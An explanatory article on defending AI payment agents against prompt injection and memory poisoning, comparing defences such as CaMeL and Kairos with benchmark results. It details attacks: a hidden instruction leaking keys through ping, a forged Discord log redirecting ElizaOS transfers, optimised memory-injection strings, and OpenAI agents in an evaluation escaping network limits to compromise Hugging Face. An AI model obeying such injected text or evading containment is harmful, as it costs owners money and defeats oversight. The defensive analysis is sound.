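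There is still a reasonable case for model-level defences, because they leave the agent free to take on open-ended tasks whose steps nobody could list beforehand. They can also reduce harm that involves no forbidden tool call, such as bad advice about which website is genuine. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors block some unsophisticated attacks, and much of the malicious text on the open web is probably unsophisticated. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using classifiers alongside fixed controls but advises against relying on detection alone. Detectors make the agent somewhat less useful, because they reject legitimate documents. The greater drawback for a wallet's owner is that no model-level defence can guarantee that the agent is unable to make a particular payment.

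### Treating the model as an untrusted part

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, universities and other organisations, argues that software should treat an agent's model as an operating system treats an unknown program. The model can request anything, but a separate component called a reference monitor checks each request against a written policy before it is carried out. The monitor has to see every request, and the model must have no way to alter the monitor or the policy.

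The paper examines eleven attacks on real products, and in all of them information flowed somewhere it should not have. One targeted Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which required human approval for many commands but not for ping, a command that tests a network connection. A hidden instruction in a code file made the agent read secret keys and include them in the address it passed to ping. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker. A payment agent would have a similar flaw if its software checked transfers closely but let the model approve token spending or fill in a payment's reference field without restriction.

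According to the paper, these safeguards would still be needed even if models became robust, because a model's decision would still depend on how it read ambiguous language and could vary between runs. Another objection is that capable agents will find a way around the monitor. In 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal evaluation compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although the evaluation was supposed to restrict their network access. They used a shared service for downloading software packages, which could make internet requests on their behalf. According to the paper, this happened because the monitoring was incomplete, and it does not prove that containment is impossible.

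That reply is fair, but it also shows how easily a designer can overlook an indirect route. Payments are in one respect easier to control than general internet access, because money can usually leave a wallet only through a signature or a payment company's interface, and a developer can put a check at those few points. These checks do not help if the agent can run arbitrary commands on the machine that holds the key.

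The theft from Grok's wallet showed that checking identity alone is not enough. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised.

### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) is the best-known attempt to build such a system for agents. Edoardo Debenedetti, AgentDojo's first author, and other researchers published it in 2025. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to give tools to one model and untrusted text to another. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes the parts of the original design. The request "pay this month's electricity bill from my inbox" illustrates how they work together.

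1. **Planning.** A privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the bill, extracts the amount, looks up the electricity company's account and makes the payment.
2. **Execution.** An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the email in a variable that the privileged model can refer to by name but never reads.
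3. **Extraction.** To get the amount out of the email, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. This model returns a value such as 84.20. An injection in the email can make the value wrong, but it cannot add a payment to the program.
4. **Labelling.** Every value carries a label that records where it came from and who may read it. The amount has a label showing that it came from an outside email, and the account number has one showing that it came from the owner's records. If the program combines the two, the result carries both sources.
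5. **Checking.** Before each tool call, a policy function looks at the tool, the values and their labels, then allows or denies the call. It could, for example, deny every transfer to an account number taken from an email.

The fixed plan prevents outside text from adding or reordering actions. Without the labels, an attacker could still change the details of an action already in the plan. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry can change the email's contents but not its recipient. Similarly, malicious text in a payment document could change the amount of a planned transfer, or the recipient if the program reads the recipient from the same document.

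The protection also depends on the labels being correct. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two leaks in CaMeL's tracking. In one, a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it only if the account balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when it changes, so if the balance is high, the variable keeps its public label even though it reveals that the balance isn't low. The other leak comes from the loop that retries a failed program. Whether the policy blocked an attempt reveals one bit of secret information, so a program that can retry freely can extract the whole secret one bit at a time.

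These examples involve secrets, but the same kind of gap could plausibly let an email influence a value that CaMeL still labels as trusted. The plan is also hard to inspect before it runs, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes to features of Python such as variables whose type can change during execution.

Garby and colleagues built an alternative and proved by computer that its rules for tracking labels are correct. Their agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tests. The proof covers how labels spread through a program, but not whether the owner's policy permits the right payments.

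### What CaMeL costs

*SecureClaw* (2026), a paper from the developers of a competing system, reports their run of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. It also gives results for Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls by policy.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed, no attack | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 | 195 of 629 |
| SecureClaw | 4 of 629 | 59 of 97 | 356 of 629 |
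| Progent | 24 of 629 | 59 of 97 | 337 of 629 |

In the SecureClaw team's tests, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed fewer than a third of the ordinary tasks. The team is not neutral, and it had to adapt CaMeL to its test set-up, which may have lowered the number of tasks it completed. But Garby and colleagues also found a large drop, with CaMeL completing half as many banking tasks when its policy checks were switched on.

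CaMeL plans without seeing the data whether or not the checks are on, so the further loss in that comparison came from the checks themselves. A likely reason is that many banking tasks need a value from an outside document. To pay a bill from a text file, for example, the agent has to get the amount from the file. A strict policy cannot distinguish this from an attack by looking at where the value came from.

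CaMeL's planner must write its program before any tool has run, so it can't look at a tool's output to work out how to read it, as an ordinary agent can. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) therefore had to add a description of the output format to every tool, which it describes as a modest, one-time job. Requests such as "do whatever this email asks" are a harder problem, because nobody can turn them into a plan without reading the email. More generally, *AutoDojo* (2026) argues that system-level defences need a clear specification of what the agent is supposed to do, even though they don't need to recognise an injection.

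Long plans also cost money. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), CaMeL used about 3 million input tokens and 456,000 output tokens on 17 tasks that involved operating a computer. The total was $5.40, or about 32 cents a task, with up to five attempts allowed at each. This is only a rough guide, because operating a computer takes more planning than most purchases, but 32 cents a task would be poor value for an agent that buys data at five cents a query.

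### Holding an action until the evidence is in

Kairos, a system that Hempel and colleagues built for programming agents, is designed to recover the lost usefulness. It runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and intercepts everything that leaves the machine. It uses a written policy to decide the clear cases. It holds the doubtful ones while the agent keeps working, and a language model or a person then decides them based on what the agent did next.

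On AgentDojo this reduced the attack success rate from 47.0 to 2.7 per cent. The agent completed 85.1 per cent of ordinary tasks, up from 82.7 per cent without Kairos. When Hempel and colleagues changed the system to refuse every doubtful action, the attack success rate stayed about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7 per cent of tasks. About half of the tasks completed with Kairos therefore depended on someone or something judging actions that the policy didn't settle.

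A language model that makes that judgement reads untrusted text, so an attacker can target it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to model-based monitors for this reason. Hempel and colleagues acknowledge the risk, let the model decide only the held actions, and report that their results held up against an adaptive attacker. Those results are encouraging for code changes, which a programmer can usually undo. But a blockchain payment is final, so a person or a fixed rule is a safer choice for the doubtful cases.

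Holding also suits some payments better than others. Kairos can delay an outgoing request if the agent doesn't need the reply to continue, so an invoice payment could wait until the evening. An x402 payment doesn't meet this condition because the agent is paying for data it needs for its next step.

### Simpler patterns and the Rule of Two

Few developers will build a custom interpreter, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six simpler or more general patterns. All six are based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The payment examples in the table do not come from their paper.

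| Pattern | Example in a payment agent | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns the owner's request into one of a few fixed commands, such as "pay the rent", and never sees the result | Nothing through fetched data |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside text | Change the values used in those calls |
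| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns only a number or a yes or no | Falsify the result for the attacker's own document |
| Dual model | A model without tools extracts values, and a model with tools handles them by name only | Falsify the extracted values |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models, as in CaMeL | Falsify values, unless a further check rejects them |
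| Context minimisation | The software deletes a customer's message once the model has turned it into a database query | Influence the query itself |

Patterns that give the agent more freedom also let an attacker alter more. The action selector is immune to injection through fetched data, but it can only match a request to one of a fixed set of actions. The planning patterns assume that the user's request contains no injected instructions. If the user copies a paragraph from a malicious website into the request, the injection reaches the planner directly.

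Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is easier to apply because a developer can use it before writing any code. It allows an agent at most two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. If the agent needs all three, a person must approve its actions, or the developer must find another reliable way to validate them. In Meta's example of a travel assistant that reads the web and knows the user's private details, a person confirms each deposit.

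Meta's rule builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta", which is about the theft of private data. A wallet is itself a sensitive system, and under that reading an agent that reads web pages and spends money has all three properties even if it holds no private data, so the rule does not allow it to act unsupervised. Meta also warns that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes, and that users may confirm a warning without reading it.

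### An agent that pays emailed invoices

Suppose a small company has an agent that reads its invoice mailbox and pays suppliers. The agent has all three of Meta's properties, since it reads strangers' emails, can access the company's accounts and sends money. A naive version puts each email into the context of a model that has a payment tool.

A safer version uses parts of several of the patterns. The owner's standing instruction fixes the plan, and an incoming email can start the process but not change its steps. A model without tools reads each email separately and fills in a form with a few fields, and ordinary code carries out the remaining steps.

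| Field | May it come from the email? | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Yes, as a claim | Matches it to an existing payee record, or passes the invoice to a person |
| Account number or wallet address | No | Takes it from the payee record |
| Amount | Yes, as a claim | Compares it with the purchase order |
| Currency | Yes, as a claim | Requires the currency in the payee record |
| Invoice number | Yes | Accepts only a short code and looks for an earlier payment |
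| Due date | Yes, as a claim | Pays no earlier than the agreed terms allow |
| Payment reference | No | Builds it from the invoice number |

The payee record has to come from a more reliable source than the mailbox. A person creates it when the company first deals with a supplier, and confirms any later change by calling a phone number already on file. If the agent could edit the record, an email announcing "new bank details" could again redirect payments, which the record is meant to prevent.

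Suppose the company has ordered paper for €480. An attacker sends an invoice in the supplier's name, with hidden text instructing the agent to pay a different account. The model that reads the email may well follow this instruction, but the form has no field for an account number. If the invoice matches the order, the €480 goes to the real supplier.

The amount is harder to protect. It always comes from the email, so a policy that rejected every value from outside would reject every invoice. The software needs an exception, which specialists in information flow call endorsement: it may treat an untrusted value as trusted for one purpose after a particular check. Here the check is the purchase order. If *o* is the amount ordered and *t* is the tolerance for delivery charges and rounding, the code pays an invoice for *x* only if

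*x* ≤ (1 + *t*) × *o*

For an order of €480 with a tolerance of 5 per cent, the system pays invoices of up to €504. It sends an invoice for €4,800 to a person.

Even with these checks in place, several things can still go wrong:

- A genuine supplier can overcharge within the tolerance. At €24 an order and one order a month, this comes to €288 a year, and every payment passes.
- Some bills have no purchase order. An electricity company decides the amount after the customer has used the power, so the code can only compare the bill with earlier ones or apply a limit.
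- A supplier can bill for goods it never delivered. The code needs a delivery record to notice, and somebody has to enter the delivery correctly.
- The model can match an invoice to the wrong supplier, through an error or an injection. The money then goes to a real business that the company knows, which may return it.
- An injection can make the model report that a real invoice is not an invoice. No money leaves, but the company pays late.

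Labels and payee records show where a value came from, but not whether it is true. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes the same limit for signed documents. A model that compares the invoice with the supplier's history might notice that a paper merchant has billed for consultancy, which the rules in the table would miss. If that model can only stop a payment and send it to a person, an attacker who influences it gains no new way to take money.

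Paying known suppliers is close to the best case for system-level defences, because the steps are the same every month, the recipients rarely change, and trustworthy records already exist. These defences do not depend on how an attacker words an email or which model the company uses, so the owner does not have to redesign them when a new model comes out.

An agent that looks for the cheapest data service on the web is much harder to protect. It has no record of a new seller, and it takes both the recipient and the price from the seller's own page. Having a person verify a record for each new seller would take far more time than a five-cent purchase justifies. If the owner still wants the agent to buy from unknown sellers, outside text will influence whom it pays, and the remaining protection is a limit on how much it can spend.

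## Keeping false entries out of the agent's memory

The invoice agent takes account numbers from a payee record that a person maintains. Many agents also use text from earlier conversations, which software stores and later copies back into the context. An attacker who gets a false entry into that text can influence a payment later, in a conversation with someone else.

### How a stored entry returns to the context

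A language model retains nothing between calls, so an agent's memory is a database that ordinary code writes to and reads from. According to Patlan and colleagues, ElizaOS stores its whole conversation history this way, including user identifiers, applications and individual messages. The history persists across restarts, and plugins regularly receive recent parts of it as context.

Other systems are more selective. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InjecMEM*, attacked one called MemoryOS, which stores each user message together with the agent's reply as one page. The newest pages wait in a short queue, and the software always includes them in the context. Older pages move into groups by topic. To decide whether page *p* belongs in a group, the software calculates

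sim = λ cos(*E*(*p*), *E*(*s*)) + (1 − λ) *f*(*p*, *s*)

Here *s* is a summary of the group. *E* converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the cosine measures how closely two lists agree. *f* is the overlap in keywords, from 0 to 1, and λ sets the balance between meaning and keywords. The page joins every group whose score reaches a threshold. When a user asks a new question, the software scores the groups against it and copies the most similar pages from the highest-scoring groups into the context.

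The score depends only on what a text is about. It takes no account of who wrote the text or whether it is true.

A false entry therefore has to get through three steps before it affects anything:

*P*(steered) = *P*(stored) × *P*(retrieved | stored) × *P*(obeyed | retrieved)

The published experiments measure different parts of this product, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

An injection on a web page stops working once the page leaves the agent's context, unless the software has saved the injection to memory. The software can retrieve a saved entry later, even after the user has started a new conversation and the operator has restarted the agent. Tian and colleagues give the example of a compromised tool that returns an email with hidden instructions. If the agent logs the email, the entry stays in memory even after someone repairs the tool.

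### Tampering with the database and injecting through chat

In direct memory injection, the attacker can write to the agent's database, perhaps because of a configuration error, a stolen credential or a dishonest insider. Patlan and colleagues tested this on an ElizaOS plugin for Cosmos, a group of connected blockchains. They added an instruction to the database to replace the recipient in every future transfer. A user then asked for an ordinary transfer on a test network, and the agent sent the tokens to the attacker's address. Many ElizaOS bots keep their memory with online storage services, so a leaked password for one of these services could be enough to carry out the attack. If several agents share a database, one compromised agent can also plant entries for the rest.

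In indirect memory injection, the attacker only has to get the agent to read something that its software will save. The software writes the entry with its own valid credentials, so the attacker needs no access to the database, and a stronger database password won't stop the attack.

*Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data*, on Schneier on Security, describes an early example. The security researcher Johann Rehberger got ChatGPT to store false facts about a user, such as that the user was 102 years old, and to rely on them in later conversations. He could plant them through a file in a cloud drive, an uploaded image or a web page. No money was at stake, but an agent with a wallet could store a false payment rule the same way.

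### The experiments on ElizaOS

Patlan and colleagues began with a simple prompt injection. They connected an ElizaOS agent to an account on X and gave it an Ethereum wallet. Someone then replied to the agent with a plain request to transfer 0.001 ETH to the writer's "other account". The agent made the transfer, first on Sepolia, a test network whose currency has no value, and then on Ethereum itself, where the payment was worth about two dollars.

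The researchers then placed text from X between tags and told the model to treat everything inside them as data. This stopped the attack, but the attack was weak, and similar defences failed against the adaptive attackers described in the previous section.

The defence also failed when no text had been planted. If the agent's owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel, none of the prompt-based defences on X blocked a stranger's request. The shared history included the genuine transfer, which apparently made another one look normal. An attacker could therefore wait for the owner to make a transfer before sending a request.

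In the main experiment, the researchers planted a false history through the chat service Discord. The attacker sent a single message formatted to look like a series of entries in ElizaOS's log. The message contained an invented administrator's order to send all transfers to one address, invented replies in which the agent agreed, and finally a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered only that question, but the software saved the entire message.

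The agent then received a request on X to send 0.001 ETH to a particular address. It retrieved the shared history and sent the money to the attacker's address instead. This transfer took place on the Sepolia test network, so only the simple injection moved real ETH in the study. The agent's public reply named the attacker's address as the right one, which an attentive user might have noticed, but by then the payment had gone through.

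The experiment showed that a false entry can cross from one platform to another, but it is weaker evidence of how long such an entry lasts. In *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, d'Oleire Uquillas's account on a Princeton research blog, the victim's request comes "a few days later", but the timestamps in Patlan and colleagues' screenshots are a minute apart. ElizaOS keeps its history in the database indefinitely but loads only recent parts into the context, so newer messages might push out the false entry on a busy agent.

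The Financial Cryptography 2026 version of the paper keeps the Discord experiment but leaves out the real transfer and the Cosmos test. It adds an illustration in which a false entry makes the agent copy trades with borrowed money, at 50 times leverage, while its reply to the user looks normal. A fixed list of recipients would not help here, because the attacker changes how much risk the agent takes, not where the money goes.

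### What CrAIBench measured

To measure success rates, the researchers built CrAIBench, which extends AgentDojo with blockchain tasks and a simulated memory. It has 135 multi-step tasks with 564 injections and, for testing smaller models, 31 single-step tasks with 121 injections. The conference version's overview gives the combined totals of 166 tasks and 685 injections.

The multi-step tasks fall into three groups:

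- Chain has 25 tasks, such as withdrawing the amount of ETH the user last deposited, and 50 blunt injections.
- Trading has 78 tasks and 390 injections, worded to seem plausible in many situations.
- DAO/NFT has 32 tasks and 124 injections, the most manipulative in the set. Its tasks include voting in organisations that run on a blockchain and creating digital collectibles.

Each model ran with three different developer instructions. The default gave no security advice, the "secure" version warned about suspicious text in memory and tool results, and the "confirmation" version required the user's approval before any transaction. All three marked retrieved text as data. Adding up the detailed results across the three groups gives these attack success rates:

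| Model | Prompt injection: default / secure / confirmation | Memory injection: default / secure / confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 59% / 58% / 18% | 93% / 92% / 62% |
| GPT-4o | 74% / 29% / 5% | 95% / 77% / 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% / 13% / 13% | 78% / 64% / 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2% / 1% / 1% | 75% / 51% / 40% |

The paper's headline figure for memory injection against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model, is 55.1 per cent. This figure pools results from all three instructions, so it describes neither an unprotected agent nor a well-protected one.

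The table supports a somewhat narrower conclusion than Patlan and colleagues' claim that memory injection is much more powerful than prompt injection. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the default instructions, the two attacks did about equally well. Adding a warning to the instructions reduced the success of prompt injection far more than that of memory injection. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted prompt injection even without a warning, but still followed three-quarters of the false memories.

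The confirmation instructions look better in the table than they would in practice. GPT-4o completed only 25 of the 135 ordinary tasks with them, compared with 122 under the default instructions, probably because the test had no user to give approval and the agent stopped to wait for it. When a user is present, the request for approval may contain the false information. According to d'Oleire Uquillas, the agent would ask for permission and still offer the attacker's address as the default.

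Two features of CrAIBench probably made memory injection look more dangerous than it is. First, the test puts the false entry straight into the context as a retrieved memory, so it measures only the last factor in the formula, *P*(obeyed | retrieved). A real attacker would also have to get the entry stored and retrieved. Second, in the sample transcript, the false memory arrives in a message marked as coming from the user, while ordinary fetched data arrives as a tool result. Models learn to give less weight to instructions in tool results, so part of the gap may come from how the test labelled the memory. The result would still apply to real agents that label memory the same way, and many may do so. Moving recalled memory into a tool result would be an easy change to test.

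However, the researchers gave prompt injection some advantages too. The injected prompts addressed the user and the model by name and used the wording that had worked best in AgentDojo, while the memory entries had only a neutral introduction. The pattern also held outside finance, in a small test with nine web-browsing tasks where Patlan and colleagues tried to make an agent leak a user's name, birth date and address. Warnings and delimiters largely stopped prompt injection, even when the attacker placed it in every page the agent retrieved, but a single false entry in the history still succeeded in some cases.

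CrAIBench tested four models that OpenAI and Anthropic released between May 2024 and February 2025. (The Princeton blog post also lists Gemini, but the paper has no results for it.) Tian and colleagues published their attack in August 2026 but tested it on small open models from 2024. Neither study shows how often a false memory would steer the models that run agents in late 2026. Newer models may well do better, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results are a good reason to test memory separately instead of relying on a low prompt-injection score.

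### Detectors and retraining

Patlan and colleagues also tried three detectors on an agent using GPT-4o. PromptGuard 2 did best but still missed around half of the false entries. Data Sentinel made hardly any difference and falsely flagged 40 per cent of harmless user tasks. The researchers suspect that the detectors look for commands and so miss false memories, which read like records of commands the agent accepted long ago.

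Retraining the model worked better. The team took Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further on 2,199 blockchain requests that came with false memories and 3,000 harmless requests. Each example included a short line of reasoning, written by GPT-4o, that led to the correct tool call. On the 31 single-step tasks, the results were as follows:

| Version of Qwen | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed, no attack |
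|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.1% | 44.6% | 83.9% |
| Original model with security instructions | 55.4% | 19.0% | 83.9% |
| Retrained model | 1.7% | 85.1% | 87.1% |

The number of successful attacks fell from 103 to 2 out of 121. The attack success rate was higher, at about 8.3 per cent, when the examples left out the reasoning. When the team left out the harmless requests and trained on attacks alone, the model completed only about 80 per cent of ordinary tasks.

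The drop is large, but the test was fairly easy because each task took one step and the attacks were fixed in advance. MetaSecAlign also looked strong on fixed attacks until attackers adapted to it. Nobody has published a test of the retrained Qwen model against attacks that adapt to it. An owner who uses a commercial model usually cannot retrain it this way without the provider's cooperation.

### An attack that needs one message

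CrAIBench leaves out storage and retrieval, but Tian and colleagues tested the whole attack sequence. Their attacker sends one message to an agent and cannot read or edit its memory. The attacker wants the agent to give a fixed response whenever any user later asks about a chosen topic, such as health or finance.

The message has two parts. The first is a long passage full of words people commonly use when asking about the topic, so that the memory software files the page under that topic and retrieves it later. The second is a short string of tokens that makes the model more likely to give the chosen response. A program finds this string by repeatedly changing a few tokens, checking how probable the chosen response has become, and keeping the best version. It averages that probability over many sample contexts because the attacker cannot know what other memories will surround the page or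 where in the context it will appear.

The attack's main limitation is that this search requires the model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but the companies behind the leading commercial models do not release theirs.

MemoryOS retrieved the malicious page for 46.5 per cent of later questions on the topic. When it did, the model gave the attacker's response 76.6 per cent of the time. The attack therefore worked in about 36 per cent of cases (0.465 × 0.766). On MemGPT, another memory system, it worked in 18 per cent. Earlier injection methods, paired with the same kind of topical passage, never produced the attacker's response.

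The software retrieved the malicious page less often as other conversations accumulated, but it still did so for 35 per cent of the first fifty questions on the topic, compared with 61 per cent of first questions. If the model followed the page equally often throughout, that one message would steer about 14 of 50 answers. In a smaller test on finance, where the rest of the memory was real users' conversations, the attack worked about 41 per cent of the time.

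The attack did not transfer well between models. A string built for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had no effect on the 14-billion version. A string built on two smaller versions together did work on the 14-billion version, 64 per cent of the time once the agent retrieved it. A string built for Qwen and Mistral failed completely on Llama. But an attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses can join several strings together, and a message with three of them worked on all three models.

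The chosen response in these tests was an insult, so the tests do not show that the method can trigger a payment. It plausibly could, because a tool call is also text that a model writes, but the string would have to make the model output a valid recipient and amount in the right format.

Filters gave limited protection here as well. Three detectors that checked each page before it entered the context lowered the retrieval rate only to 35 to 39 per cent. A filter that rejected any text to which a small language model assigned a low probability stopped the attack completely, but it also rejected 72 per cent of harmless pages.

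The attacks assume very different kinds of access:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attack achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the Cosmos agent's database | Permission to write to the database | Redirected a transfer on a test network |
| False history on Discord | One message to an agent with shared memory | Redirected a transfer on a test network |
| Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT | A file, image or page that the chatbot reads | Stored false facts that affected later conversations |
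| InjecMEM | One message, and a copy of the agent's model | Fixed response to 36% of questions on a topic (MemoryOS) |

The Discord attack is the most worrying of these for a wallet's owner, because it targeted a payment and required no copy of the model, no search and no access to the database.

### Whether a list of permitted actions is enough

Shaw Walters, who created ElizaOS, replied to the Princeton study that people who run agents should use allowlists to limit the actions an agent can call, just as a web developer should not give visitors a button that runs harmful code. Tech Brew's *AI agents may be vulnerable to financial attacks* reports that he also said operators can require validation and authentication before an agent pays.

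Patlan answered that the attack defeats defences based on a user's role. The false memory takes effect only when an authorised person asks for a transfer. It changes the recipient, so the request passes the check on who is asking but the money goes to the attacker.

Both are right, but about different restrictions. A list of permitted actions would not have stopped the redirected transfer, because making transfers was the agent's job, and neither would checking the user's identity. A list of permitted recipients would have stopped it if ordinary code enforced the list and the attacker could not add an address. Patlan and colleagues suggest such a list, along with confirmation outside the chat, by email or phone. They also point out that the list would be impractical for someone who often pays new addresses, and that an attacker may trick a user into adding an address.

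### A procedure for protecting memory

The tests of memory attacks covered warnings, detectors and retraining. The five measures below follow from how the attacks work, but neither Patlan and colleagues nor Tian and colleagues measured how any of them affects the success rate. Some block a particular attack path by design, while others probably only make an attack harder.

**Ordinary code should record who wrote each entry.** It should store the author's account, the platform and the time in separate fields that the text of a message cannot change. The Discord attack worked partly because neither ElizaOS nor the model checked where an entry came from, so one person's message could pass for a conversation among several. Showing the model the author's name may help it recognise such a message, but the model could still be misled. Patlan and colleagues therefore call for checking an entry's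 origin before the agent acts on it.

The record must also carry over to summaries. If software assigns each source *s* a level of trust *t*(*s*), an entry *e* that combines several sources should receive the lowest of them:

*t*(*e*) = min(*t*(*s*₁), …, *t*(*s*ₙ))

Suppose the owner has level 2, a known supplier level 1 and a stranger level 0. A summary of a conversation among them then has level 0, the lowest of the three, even though the agent wrote it. Without this rule, an attacker's sentence would gain authority each time the agent summarised it.

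A cryptographic signature on each entry can reveal direct tampering, as long as the signing key is not in the database. A false entry added through indirect injection would still pass the signature check, because the agent's software would have signed it like any other.

The code that searches the database should return only entries belonging to the user whose request the agent is handling. If the code identifies users correctly, a stranger's message on Discord would then never enter the context of the owner's request on X. But ElizaOS's users would lose a shared history that they value. In organisations that vote on shared funds, agents use it to remind members of earlier decisions. One compromise is to let an agent with shared memory answer questions and to give the wallet to a second agent that cannot read that memory. Separating users' memories also does not protect against a malicious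 document that the owner's own agent reads, which is how Rehberger's attack reached ChatGPT.

**Developers can restrict what the agent saves.** An agent that saves every message in full lets an attacker store any text that fits within the message limit. A payment agent could instead save a few fixed fields, such as a preferred currency chosen from a list. Free text is riskier, even after a model has rewritten it. Tian and colleagues designed their attack for systems that store the original wording, and they acknowledge that rewriting might require a different approach. But they also cite work on "zombie agents", in which injections persist through memory updates, so a summary may still contain an injection.

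**A payee's address or a permission should never come from free-text memory.** This measure matters most for money because it still works after the other four have failed. The payment code should accept a recipient only from the payee record or from the owner's current, authenticated request. In the Discord attack, the requester had typed the correct address, so comparing it with the address in the tool call would have blocked the payment. The same applies to spending limits, approvals and trading settings. If the owner sets the maximum leverage in a configuration file that the agent cannot edit, a remembered instruction to use 50 times leverage has no effect.

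A confirmation message should likewise take the address from the transaction itself, not from the model's description of it. A name from the payee record is easier for a person to check than an address, which requires comparing two long strings of characters.

**The owner can review entries and let them expire.** Text from strangers might expire after a week, and text from known suppliers after a few months. Tian and colleagues' results suggest that waiting for newer conversations to bury a false entry is not enough. If the owner deletes a false entry, summaries that repeat it may remain, so the software needs the record of sources to find them. Records of completed payments should not expire, because the agent needs them to avoid paying twice, and they belong in a separate ledger.

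The invoice agent could follow these rules and still have a useful memory:

| Entry | Who may write it | When it expires | What it may affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred payment day | The owner, from a list of options | When the owner changes it | Timing, within the agreed terms |
| "The supplier's office is closed in August" | The model, from an email | After a month | The wording of replies |
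| "This invoice looks unusual" | The model, from an invoice | After a person has reviewed it | Whether to hold the payment |
| Account number, limit or approval | Nobody; it stays outside the memory | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Under the third row, untrusted text can stop a payment but can't affect it in any other way. An attacker who planted many such warnings could delay the company's bill payments and overwhelm the reviewer with false alarms, but the money would stay in the account.

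## Keeping payments correct when the agent loses its memory

An agent can make a wrong payment even if every entry in its memory is true, because something it needed is no longer there. This can happen in four ways:

- A crash stops the agent before its software has saved what it recently learned.
- A forced new session gives the agent an empty conversation because the old one cannot continue.
- Compaction leaves a fact or a standing instruction out of its summary.
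- An attacker deletes stored information, or gets the software to leave it out of a summary.

The best-documented loss of money, in February 2026, came after a crash and a forced new session. The evidence on compaction consists of several experiments, one of which included a purchase limit, and an incident involving emails. Researchers have demonstrated deliberate memory deletion on ChatGPT and in simulations, but no public report seems to describe a wallet emptied that way.

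### What Lobstar Wilde lost

Lobstar Wilde was an agent with its own X account and a wallet on Solana, a blockchain whose currency is SOL. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built it on OpenClaw, a framework for personal agents, and gave it about $50,000 in SOL. Strangers then created a token called LOBSTAR in the agent's name and sent the agent 5 per cent of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and sending it to people who begged for money on X.

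On 22 February 2026 a user asked the agent for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent bought about $300 worth of tokens and then sent the user everything it held. This came to 52,439,283 tokens, according to Chloe's (2026) ChainCatcher article *"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars*. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (pashpashpash) explains that nobody had hacked the agent or injected a prompt, and traces the mistake to a session that had failed earlier that day.

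OpenClaw has three layers of memory. The first is the conversation, with recent messages, tool calls and their results. The second is a set of text files on disk that hold the agent's personality and long-term notes. The software copies these files into the context at the start of every session. The third is a search index that finds passages in those files by meaning, so it cannot find anything the agent never wrote down.

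When a conversation gets long, OpenClaw normally prompts the model to save anything important to the files, then compacts the conversation. This time it did neither. The transcript contained a tool call whose name exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit. The provider rejected the whole request before the model could process it, and every later request failed too because it contained the same transcript. Pash tried to compact the conversation by hand, but that failed with the same error because compaction also needs the model to read the transcript. He had to start a new session.

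The new session had the files but not the conversation. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes the same split in agents of this type, where a restart clears the conversation but not the notes on disk. A restart can therefore erase balance information held only in the conversation and leave an attacker's planted note on disk.

Pash told the agent to read its old conversations and catch up. It recovered its interests, its manner and its habit of sending tokens to beggars, but not the fact that it already owned 52 million tokens. That fact may well have been in the old transcripts, which were still on disk. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar lack of benefit from full records. Before each compaction, the researchers saved a complete copy of the conversation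 and told the agent where it was. This did not improve any model's score in tests of replicating research papers, and one model's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

According to Pash, the agent checked its balance only after buying the tokens for the tetanus patient. It saw 52 million tokens and treated them all as ones it had just bought.

### The subtraction that the agent skipped

At Pash's valuation of $450,000, each token was worth about 0.86 cents (450,000 ÷ 52,439,283), so $300 bought about 35,000 tokens. The right amount to send was

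amount = balance after the purchase − balance before it

With a purchase of exactly 35,000 tokens, this would have been 52,439,283 − 52,404,283 = 35,000. The agent sent about 1,500 times as much.

The agent read the correct balance but did not have the earlier balance to compare it with, so an instruction to "always check the wallet before paying" would not have prevented the transfer.

### Why the loss has several prices

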